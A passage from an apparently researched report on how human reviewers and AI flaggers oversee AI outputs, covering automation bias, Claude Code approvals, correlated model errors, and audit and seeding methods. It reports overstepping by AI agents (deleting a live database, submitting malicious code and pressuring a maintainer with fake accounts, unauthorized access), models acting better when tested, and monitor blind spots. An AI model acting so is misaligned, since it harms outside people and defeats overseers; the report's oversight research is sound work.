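Two of those ten people got 90% and 88% of the questions right, better than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly everyone in the main experiment. Seeing the AI's answer may therefore pull both weak and strong reviewers toward the AI's accuracy, though ten people are too few to establish this. If it does, a company would gain by showing the answer to its weakest reviewers and lose by showing it to its best.

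It is also unclear what the two best people did differently. The researchers trained a newer model, GPT-4o, on 72 records of their research, but it performed no better than when they simply asked it the questions.

In theory, reviewers make fewer errors if they judge an item before they see the flag. All the participants here recorded an opinion before they saw GPT-4's answer, and most still ended up close to GPT-4's accuracy, but their first opinion was only a guess. In a proper test, some people would finish their research before they saw the answer, and others would see the answer first.

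### Which parts of an AI fact-check help

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that reviewers might always defer to an AI's answer if they are "spoon-fed" it with a persuasive explanation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), also mostly from Google DeepMind, tested which parts of an AI's output cause this deference.

Their participants had to decide whether a single sentence from an answer by Gemini, Google's AI model, was accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already labeled all 1,918 sentences. An AI fact-checker worked through each sentence in steps. For a sentence that called strawberries a good source of vitamin C, it would:

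1. split the sentence into separate claims;
2. search the web for evidence on each claim;
3. pick out the most relevant quotations;
4. explain how the quotations bear on each claim;
5. give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The fact-checker did this 50 times per sentence, and its final verdict was the most common one. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with that verdict.

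The main comparison used the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, 62% or less. The AI's verdict was right on only 60.5% of them. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated sentences. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
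| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict only | Better than no help | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better than no help | Worse than no help |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse than no help |
| Two opposing fact-checks | No clear change | No clear change |

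The figure of about 45% follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Only search results with quotations raised overall accuracy significantly, from 67.3% to 73.3%. People who saw the verdict with its reasoning were the most accurate when the verdict was right, but they lost nearly all of that gain when it was wrong. A company that measured only overall accuracy would have seen little change and missed the over-reliance.

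People who saw a verdict without reasons or confidence also did somewhat worse when the verdict was wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant. So the experiment doesn't show that a plain flag is safe.

Signal detection theory shows the difference between evidence and verdicts more clearly. A hit here means disagreeing with a wrong AI verdict, whether or not the person saw that verdict, and a false alarm means disagreeing with a correct one.

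| What people saw | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Search results and quotations | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 1.0 | 0.6 |

These are rough figures calculated from group averages. Quotations mainly made people better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were much more willing to agree with the AI, and slightly worse at spotting its mistakes, than people who saw only the quotations. In theory, automation bias caused by flags would produce both effects.

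The opposing fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate, had no clear effect. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them because this group had twice as much text to read as any other. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who read opposing arguments caught more of the model's mistakes, but they could also question the model.

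People still relied too much on the AI despite warnings and a financial incentive. Everyone who had AI help read several notices that it could be wrong. In a follow-up, people could double their hourly pay by rating at least 80% of sentences correctly. When the AI's verdict was wrong, those who saw the verdict and reasoning still did worse than people without help.

The benefit of evidence did not last either. As people in the same pool gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, quotations no longer improved their ratings of the 280 hard sentences, and the full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them less accurate overall. A company that tests a review tool on new staff could therefore choose one that makes the same staff less accurate a few months later.

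### Errors that no reviewer sees

The 280 sentences were part of a larger setup in which Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and sent people only the rest. Unlike a moderation queue, this setup gave people the sentences on which the AI was least confident, regardless of its verdict.

Combining human and AI verdicts was more accurate than using the AI alone. The AI alone scored 87.7% on all 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the majority vote of several people without AI help replaced the AI's verdict on the 280 uncertain sentences, and to 91.3% when the people voting had search results and quotations.

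Some of the last increase may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. Reviewers with more practice later reached 90.3% without AI help. The researchers also picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure success, so it might work less well on new ones.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | Wrong AI verdicts | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
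| 62% or less | 280 | About 111 | People |
| More than 62% | 1,638 | About 125 | The AI alone |

More than half of the AI's mistakes were on sentences that nobody reviewed because the AI was confident about them. Reviewers who were shown quotations got about 43 of their 280 sentences wrong, so roughly three-quarters of the errors that remained after review were on the unreviewed sentences. Even perfect reviewers could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Catching the rest would have required sending people more sentences, and on most of those the AI was more accurate than people.

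### Critic models

A critic model reads another model's output and describes the problems it finds. In 2024, OpenAI published an early example, CriticGPT, which looked for bugs in code written by AI. According to a summary by Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people who worked with it did no better than it did alone. A critic that reports more problems catches more real ones but also reports more false ones, just as a flagger does when its threshold is lowered.

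Some researchers tried to improve on a single critic by having two models argue opposite sides in front of a person. Jain and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Debate helped when the models knew something the person did not, such as the contents of a text that only the models could read, and otherwise made little difference.

AI critics have improved a great deal. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. A reviewing agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, and they repeated each other's points far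 more often than human reviewers did.

The scientists' ratings measure the quality of the flags. An editor using the flags would still have to recognize the incorrect ones, and the ratings don't show how well an editor could do that.

### Checking adverts made by AI

In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) describe human review at their company, Anoki, which generates 15-second video adverts from online product listings. The models sometimes add a pocket to a pair of trousers or garble the text on a label, so people check each advert before anyone uses it.

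Several AI flaggers, which the company calls judges, check an advert's product, the rest of the scene, pronunciation, script, sound and captions. Reviewers answer questions on the same six subjects. Each finding appears next to the matching question, and the reviewer must accept or reject it. Accepting a finding copies it into the reviewer's answer. Reviewers watch the whole advert, so they can add problems that the flaggers missed.

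Five employees reviewed 120 adverts with 562 scenes. The product flagger marked 70% of the scenes, and reviewers accepted 75% of its findings. A majority of the reviewers marked the product as wrong in 60% of scenes.

In a separate test on 120 scenes from other adverts, people had labeled the product without seeing any flags. The flagger caught 26 of the 29 scenes they considered defective, but it marked 56 scenes in all, so its precision was only 46%. It is tempting to conclude that reviewers accepted many false findings. Agarwaal and colleagues point out that the reviewed adverts probably contained more defects, which would make the flagger's precision higher. A calculation shows how much depends on this:

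| | If the flagger raised false alarms at the same rate as in the test | If defects were as common as in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a defective product | 65% | 24% |
| Harmless scenes flagged | 33% | 64% |
| Precision of the flags | 84% | 31% |

Both columns assume the flagger caught the same share of defects as before. In the first case, reviewers who accepted 75% of findings may have been too strict. In the second, they accepted more than twice as many as they should have. The true figures could lie between the two.

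### The same adverts without flags

To learn how the flags affected reviews, Agarwaal and colleagues had two people review 60 of the adverts (280 scenes) with the flaggers' findings hidden. One was new to the adverts, and the other had reviewed them about two weeks earlier with the findings on screen.

| Reviewer | Findings | Scenes marked "product wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in the original review | Shown | 58% |
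| Returning reviewer, original review | Shown | 57% |
| Returning reviewer, two weeks later | Hidden | 19% |
| New reviewer | Hidden | 33% |

The same reviewer marked three times as many scenes with the findings as without them. This strongly supports the prediction that people block flagged items more readily. The reviewer might have remembered some findings in the second round, which would have made the gap smaller. But only two people took part, both were company staff, and this reviewer saw the findings first.

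The comparison measures how much reviewers marked, not how accurate they were. Nobody independently labeled these 280 scenes, so the extra marks could be real defects that reviewers miss without help or false alarms that they accepted.

Some evidence suggests that the defects were real. Reviewers rejected 153 of the pronunciation flagger's 187 flags, so they were not accepting everything. The two people who worked without findings agreed only slightly better than chance on which scenes had a defective product (a kappa of 0.17), so each probably missed defects that the other caught, unless their standards differed. The gap also remained when reviewers without findings spent at least 4.1 minutes on a review. In those reviews they marked 35% of scenes, compared with 65% in the original review of the same adverts.

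Other evidence fits either explanation. When reviewers could see the findings, their marks agreed much more, with a kappa of 0.61. But people who accept the same suggestions will agree even if the suggestions are wrong. Of the unflagged problems on scenes that several people reviewed, 90% were marked by only one reviewer. These could be subtle defects that the others missed, or mistakes.

Reviewers' treatment of different flaggers also fits the theory of compliance. They accepted about 18% of pronunciation flags, and in a separate blind check of more recent adverts, 21% of such flags were right. People can hear a mispronounced word at once, but checking a product's shape means comparing a moving image with several photographs, so reviewers may rely more on the flagger. They accepted 90% of findings about garbled text, which is easy to see, and 61% of those about shape, color or markings.

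Reviewers found most script problems without the script flagger's help, which shows the risk of assuming that no flag means no problem. If the company had skipped the script question whenever the flagger found nothing, it would have left the question out of 60 of the 88 reviews in which somebody marked a script problem.

Flags did not save time here, because reviewers still had to watch everything. The median review took 4.1 minutes with flags and 2.9 without. The flags may have kept the returning reviewer attentive. Without them, this reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts and 12% in the last 20, while the time per review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags, the share of scenes marked stayed between 50% and 61%. The new reviewer also sped up but kept marking about the same share of scenes, so it is unclear how common this decline is.

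### Approving what a coding agent does

A coding agent writes and runs software on someone's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. These requests work like a crude flagger that marks every action of a certain type, harmful or not, so nearly all of them concern harmless actions.

Claude Code users approve most permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for approval.

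An approval rate measures agreement, so it has the same weakness as an override rate. If 99 out of 100 commands are safe, careful users should approve about 99 of the 100. The rejected plans are not clear evidence that users checked more closely for danger either, because a user may reject a safe plan that is not what they wanted.

Anthropic used a seeded item to measure whether people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers changed the text of a permission request to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

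| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode, a classifier built to replace the requests, caught 89% of the same commands. Adding human review to the classifier would have caught only six more, because the testers caught just 5% of the dangerous commands it allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

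Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The low-prevalence effect or fatigue could explain this. People who clicked without reading may also have reached their fiftieth request sooner, which would mean the later group contained more careless testers from the start.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than most users, and their catch rate may differ from that of a programmer who could lose a week's work. The published figures also leave out how often testers rejected safe commands, so it is unclear whether the testers were bad at telling unsafe commands from safe ones or had settled into approving everything.

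Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the seeded test because users chose which mode to work in and an AI model graded the harm.

In earlier tests, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

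### How experience changes supervision

Many users had stopped approving each action before auto mode became the default. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off.

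Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent approve its own actions more often, but also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

The change resembles switching AutoModerator from "filter" to "report", because people now act after the event instead of before it. That works well for mistakes they can undo, such as a badly written function, and poorly for a deleted database. Users may interrupt more because they are better at spotting trouble, or because agents that work alone for longer give them more to interrupt. The study counted what people did, so it can't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

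Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, changes which actions users are asked to approve. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Users therefore get fewer requests, and a larger share of them should involve real risk. By the theory of rare targets, people should judge these requests more carefully than the routine ones they used to approve. Anthropic could test this by placing a dangerous command among the new requests, as it did with the old ones.

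## What carries over to AI oversight and how to check a pipeline

Anthropic learned how rarely its testers caught dangerous commands only because it had planted the commands itself. A team overseeing an AI model needs checks like this more than a subreddit does, because several things that help moderators notice a flagger's mistakes are weaker or missing in AI oversight.

### Who knows the rules

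Moderators usually belong to the community they moderate, so they understand its jokes. If AutoModerator keeps hiding harmless posts, someone on the team can rewrite the rule. A reviewer of a model's outputs may instead work for a contractor, follow a policy someone else wrote, and have no access to the flagger's settings. In the refund example, this reviewer could clear the reply about Friday but couldn't stop the flagger from flagging similar replies.

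Many moderators are in a similar position, though, because often only one or two people on a team write its AutoModerator rules. Research on how moderators tune their rules therefore applies mainly to the people who configure an AI flagger. Reviewers who only work through the queue are more like the moderators who don't write rules. Even moderators who know their community sometimes judge the same comment differently.

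Those reviewers may not realize how much their queue depends on the setup. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable setups that differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples. All eight matched human coders on 68% to 70% of the questions. For each setup, Yorke then flagged every answer with a score below 0.99 for human review. This flagged 0.9% of the answers from one setup and 41.0% from another. Part of the difference may come from how Yorke extracted the score, which in some setups could come from a point before the model's final answer. But a reviewer who saw only the queue couldn't tell that a different prompt would have made it 45 times as long.

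Ghanem adds that an automated check can only compare an item with a stated rule, so a person has to decide whether the rule is right. On Reddit, the moderators who see a rule's results can usually get it changed. A company's reviewers need a way to reach whoever is responsible for the policy.

### Long and technical work

A moderator can often judge a comment in seconds. But a coding agent may run hundreds of commands on one task, and a reviewer may have to understand the program to tell whether any of them did harm. In the example of 100,000 outputs, reviewing the queue of 2,440 items takes about 41 hours at a minute each, but would take 1,220 hours at half an hour each.

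Hiring more reviewers may not solve this for long. Naito points out that the number of items and the time each one needs can both grow, and that the two effects multiply. If the workload grew by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers would let them keep up for only 2.6 more years.

A long task can also contain violations that no single step reveals. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), good monitoring can expose mistakes and unauthorized actions, and can also show that a system is pursuing a strategy nobody approved. Each command in such a strategy might look harmless by itself.

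Reviewers who lack time to read the full record may rely on the agent's own summary. AI judges already seem to do this. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an agent has completed a computer task. Two-thirds of their errors were accepting an incomplete task as finished, which was the most common error for every judge. The judges relied far more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots. People might be more skeptical, but a reviewer with a few minutes and a confident summary could easily make the same mistake.

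Moderators face a milder version of the problem, since most leave the queue at least sometimes to read the surrounding conversation. Many chatbot replies are as short as a comment. The moderation studies are therefore a fair guide to reviewing chatbot replies but a poor guide to reviewing a day's work by an agent.

### Irreversible actions

On Wikipedia, people eventually reverted the vandalism that stayed up during ClueBot NG's outages, but an AI agent may do something that nobody can reverse. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial of a coding platform in which an agent deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes. The data survived only because the platform had a snapshot.

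In July 2026, during a security test at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project outside the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that this caused no real-world harm. If the maintainer had accepted the code, removing it later would not have protected people who had already installed it.

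Some harm from online posts is permanent, because a person who has read a threat can't unread it, while programmers can easily reverse many of the changes an agent makes to code. Ghanem therefore proposes setting the level of human control for each type of action, and treats reversibility as the most important of five criteria. An agent could take easily reversed actions by itself, within limits a person sets in advance, and someone would check a sample afterwards. It would wait for approval before doing anything irreversible. Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, checking a sample will catch more mistakes than asking someone to approve each one. This is still a hypothesis, but it is consistent with Anthropic's testers catching fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on.

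Irreversible harm also affects where to set the threshold. In the earlier calculation, a missed violation did ten times as much harm as a wrongly blocked output, and a reviewer should block an unflagged output only if its wording was 195 times more typical of a violation than of an acceptable output. If a missed violation did 1,000 times as much harm, wording about twice as typical of a violation would be enough. A threshold that suits a forum could therefore be far too high for an agent that can delete a database.

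### Who notices a mistake

Someone whose post is removed can ask moderators to restore it, but when a flagger blocks a chatbot's reply, the customer may get a vaguer answer and never learn that a better one existed. The difference is one of degree, since moderators don't hear about every wrongful removal either. Complaints may be a better way to find wrongful blocks with coding agents, because a programmer is likely to notice when a blocked command holds up the work.

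Missed violations are harder to learn about, because the person harmed may not be the user and may not know that an AI model was involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth, which happened in January, was in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. Anthropic came across that set in August 2026 while gathering material to share with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

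Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. People spending a minute on each would have needed more than 150,000 hours. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is only mildly reassuring, because a scan that caught half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Since Claude was reviewing the work of Claude models, it may also have overlooked the same things they did.

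### Flaggers that make the same mistakes as the model

AutoModerator has little in common with the people whose posts it checks, but an AI flagger may come from the same company as the model it checks, have much the same training data, or even be the same model. If both learned the same wrong figure for a drug's safe dose, the model may recommend that dose and the flagger may miss the error.

Adding a second flagger helps only if it catches violations that the first one misses. In the 100,000-output example, the first flagger misses 50 of the 500 violations. A second flagger with the same recall would reduce the number missed to about five if the two made their mistakes independently, but all 50 would still be missed if both missed the same items. The second flagger could also add up to 1,990 false alarms to the queue.

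Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, investigated how often models make the same mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common, so the researchers needed a measure that allows for accuracy. They called it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

```
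CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, based on the probability each gives to every option. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 is the highest possible score. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 79%, their score is about 0.39.

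The main experiment used nine models as judges, 39 models to be judged and 8,707 difficult questions. Each of the 39 models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers gave its accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked its free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects real quality, because a model that resembles a good judge is likely to be good itself. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model had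 scored lower than the Llama model, at 41% compared with 51%.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. If the trend continues, AI flaggers will become less independent of the models they check just as people come to depend more on the flaggers.

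Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong answers that would tempt anyone, rather than from the models' training.

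Models from the same company agreed more often, but a flagger from a different company won't necessarily make independent errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

These studies mostly used multiple-choice questions and older models. Judging whether a reply breaks a written policy is a different task, so models' mistakes could overlap more or less there. Goel and colleagues also couldn't establish that similarity causes generous marks, because they had no way to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

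### Whether to use a flagger from the same family

Other tests give mixed results on whether judges favor text from their own model family. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen judge and a DeepSeek judge performed about equally well on text by another Qwen model, scoring 0.605 and 0.615. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had three AI judges score chatbot replies for psychological safety. The Gemini judge gave Gemini's replies an average of 4.14, compared with 3.16 from the other two judges. But Gemini was also the most lenient judge overall, scoring about 0.7 points above the average of the other two, so favoritism may explain only a small part of the gap. The GPT-5 and Claude judges were slightly harder on their own replies than the other judges were.

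The way a company presents work to the flagger also matters. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write fixes for software bugs and then rate whether the fixes were correct. They compared how well the ratings separated fixes that worked from fixes that didn't:

| When the model rated its own fix | Chance that it rated a working fix above a broken one |
|---|---|
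| In a fresh conversation | 99% |
| Later in the same conversation | 92% |
| In the same reply as the fix | 89% |

In one test, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Telling the model outright that it had written the code had little effect, and more reasoning did not consistently help.

The 99% figure shows that a model can judge its own work well on some tasks in a fresh conversation. Khullar and colleagues found little or no bias when models rated work they had not just written. A company that tests a flagger only on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well the flagger will work in use.

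Agreement among several flaggers is weak evidence that they are right. All eight of Yorke's GPT-4o setups gave the same label on about 900 questions, and that label differed from the human one on 191 of them (21%). Some of the human labels may have been wrong, but a company that sent a person only the items the setups disagreed on would not have checked any of the 191.

Ghanem proposes measuring shared mistakes directly:

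```
ρ = share of the model's own violations that the flagger misses
    / share of independently written violations that it misses
```

If ρ is 1, the flagger misses the same share of the model's violations as of human-written ones. Suppose it misses 10% of the model's violations but 4% of a comparable set that people wrote. Then ρ is 2.5, and a team that tested the flagger only on the human-written set would expect it to miss 20 of the model's violations out of 500, instead of 50. Ghanem recommends calculating ρ separately for each kind of violation and again after every change to either model.

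The violations that the flagger caught can't show what it misses, so a team has to find the model's own violations some other way, which is difficult. The team could try to provoke violations in tests, but a model that recognized the test might behave better than it does in ordinary use. Violations in ordinary use may also become harder to find. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs, from pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

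Combining different models reduces shared mistakes but does not remove them. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which AI agents wrote many versions of the same program. Letting three versions vote reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, but different versions still often failed on the same cases. Ordinary software that tests for a specific fault can be more independent because it doesn't share a language model's training, but it only catches faults that somebody thought to test for. A human reviewer can also offer a different view if they don't simply adopt the flagger's.

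### Judging before seeing the flag

A team can test whether reviewers judge for themselves by recording each reviewer's decision before and after they see the flagger's verdict. The test has to mix flagged and unflagged outputs, because reviewers know that every item in an ordinary queue was flagged, even when the score is hidden.

Suppose reviewers judge 250 of each, and experts who never see the flags settle the right answers. After seeing whether the flagger marked each item, the reviewers change 40 decisions. They correct 22 mistakes, but in the other 18 cases they replace a right answer with a wrong one, which is automation bias. Overall accuracy rises by only four items in 500, and that figure alone would not reveal the 18 new errors.

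The 500 judgments would take a little over eight hours at a minute each, plus the experts' time. The results could also mislead, because reviewers who know the verdict is coming may only guess at first, or may stick to their first answer to avoid seeming inconsistent.

A team could also make reviewers decide on every item before they see the flagger's findings, to protect against automation bias. Ghanem cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance on AI. But reviewers may miss real problems without the flagger's help, as Anoki's reviewers probably did when the company hid the findings. Jain and colleagues' results suggest a compromise in which reviewers see relevant evidence from the start but not the verdict.

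### Random audits

In a random audit, people review a random sample of outputs, including unflagged ones. The audit can reveal violations that the flagger missed and no user reported. But violations are so rare among unflagged outputs that a useful audit has to be large.

Suppose a team draws 3,000 of the 97,560 unflagged outputs in the example. Only 50 of the 97,560 are violations, so the sample would contain about 1.5 on average, and about one such sample in five would contain none. If the auditors find none, they can use the "rule of three", which says with 95% confidence that the true share of violations is below 3 divided by the sample size:

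```
3 / 3,000 = 0.1%
0.1% × 97,560 ≈ 98 violations
```

Finding nothing would therefore still allow for up to about 98 violations, twice the number actually there.

| Outputs audited | Hours at a minute each | Average number of violations in the sample | Chance that the sample contains none | Most that could remain if auditors find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 0.5 | 60% | 293 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 1.5 | 21% | 98 |
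| 10,000 | 167 | 5.1 | Less than 1% | 29 |

Auditing 3,000 unflagged outputs takes longer than reviewing the queue, and it can't give a precise estimate of recall. But it can reveal a much worse flagger, because the sample would contain about 15 violations if there were 500 among all the unflagged outputs.

These figures hold only if auditors make no mistakes, but people are most likely to miss violations when they are rare. If auditors missed 40% of violations, there could be about 163, rather than 98, even if they found none. If they wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless outputs as violations, they would report three false findings, twice the expected number of real ones. A second person should therefore check each reported violation.

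A team can find more violations for the same effort by sampling more heavily from outputs that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs contain 30 of the 50 missed violations. Auditing 1,500 of these and 1,500 of the other unflagged outputs would find about nine violations on average, compared with 1.5 in a simple random sample of 3,000. To estimate the total number of missed violations, the team would have to weight each group's results by the group's size. It should also keep sampling low-scoring outputs, because a flagger that shares the model's mistakes may give a serious violation a very low score.

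### Seeded items

Seeded items measure how well reviewers catch violations without waiting for rare real ones. Airports use a similar method. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial.

Suppose a team places 100 known violations in the queue and reviewers catch 80. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. If they do equally well on the 450 real violations in the queue, they block about 360 and let 90 through. The flagger misses another 50, so the whole pipeline stops about 360 of the 500 violations, or 72%. Perfect reviewing would stop about 90 more violations, while a perfect flagger would stop only about 40 more, because the same reviewers would miss about 10 of the 50 extra violations it sent them.

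The result for a single kind of violation would be much less certain. If the 100 items covered five kinds equally and reviewers caught 16 of the 20 involving harassment, the interval for harassment would run from about 58% to 92%. The team also needs to include known harmless items, because a reviewer who blocks everything would catch all 100 violations. It can then estimate the reviewers' sensitivity and criterion separately.

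Reviewing 100 seeded violations and 100 harmless items takes little more than three hours. Preparing them may take much longer, especially for an agent's work, where a convincing example could be a long record with one harmful step. If a reviewer approves a seeded violation, the system also has to keep it from reaching a user or running on a computer.

Reviewers may learn to recognize seeds that look artificial. Seeds taken from old violations are more realistic, but experienced reviewers may remember them. Ghanem recommends keeping the test set secret and changing it regularly, since anyone who learns what it contains can prepare for it. Even a secret set covers only the kinds of violation the team already knows about.

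Seeding can also make reviewers more alert than usual by making violations more common. In the example, adding 100 violations and 100 harmless items raises the share of violations in the queue only from 18% to 21%. But if dangerous commands normally make up one request in several thousand, even a few seeds could make them many times more common. Reviewers might then catch a larger share of the seeds than they would of real violations at the normal rate. This extra alertness is useful in an audit, where a team could hide 50 known violations among the 3,000 unflagged outputs to keep auditors attentive and to estimate how many violations they overlook.

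### Comparing overrides with the flagger's errors

A team can learn little from an override rate unless it also knows how often the flagger is wrong. In Ghanem's extreme case, a reviewer who never overrides a flagger that is known to make mistakes can't be reviewing properly.

In the 100,000-output example, 1,990 of the 2,440 flagged outputs are harmless, so careful reviewers should clear about 82% of the queue. Clearing only 60% would mean blocking at least 526 harmless outputs, and clearing 95% would mean letting at least 328 violations through. A team can run this check on decisions it has already recorded, once it has an independent estimate of the share of flagged outputs that are harmless. That estimate could come from the 250 flagged outputs that experts judged in the earlier test. If 205 of them were harmless, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 77% to 86%.

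A reviewer's clearance rate can match the flagger's error rate even when the reviewer clears the wrong outputs. Someone who cleared 82% of the queue at random would match the error rate almost perfectly but block only about 83 of the 450 violations. Seeded violations would expose this reviewer, who would catch only about 18 of 100.

Running all of these checks on one batch would take more than 60 hours, compared with about 41 for the queue. A team could spread the work by auditing 300 unflagged outputs from each of ten similar batches, at about five hours a batch. The total sample would still be 3,000, but the result would be an average across the ten batches, so the team might not notice if the flagger had become worse in the latest one.
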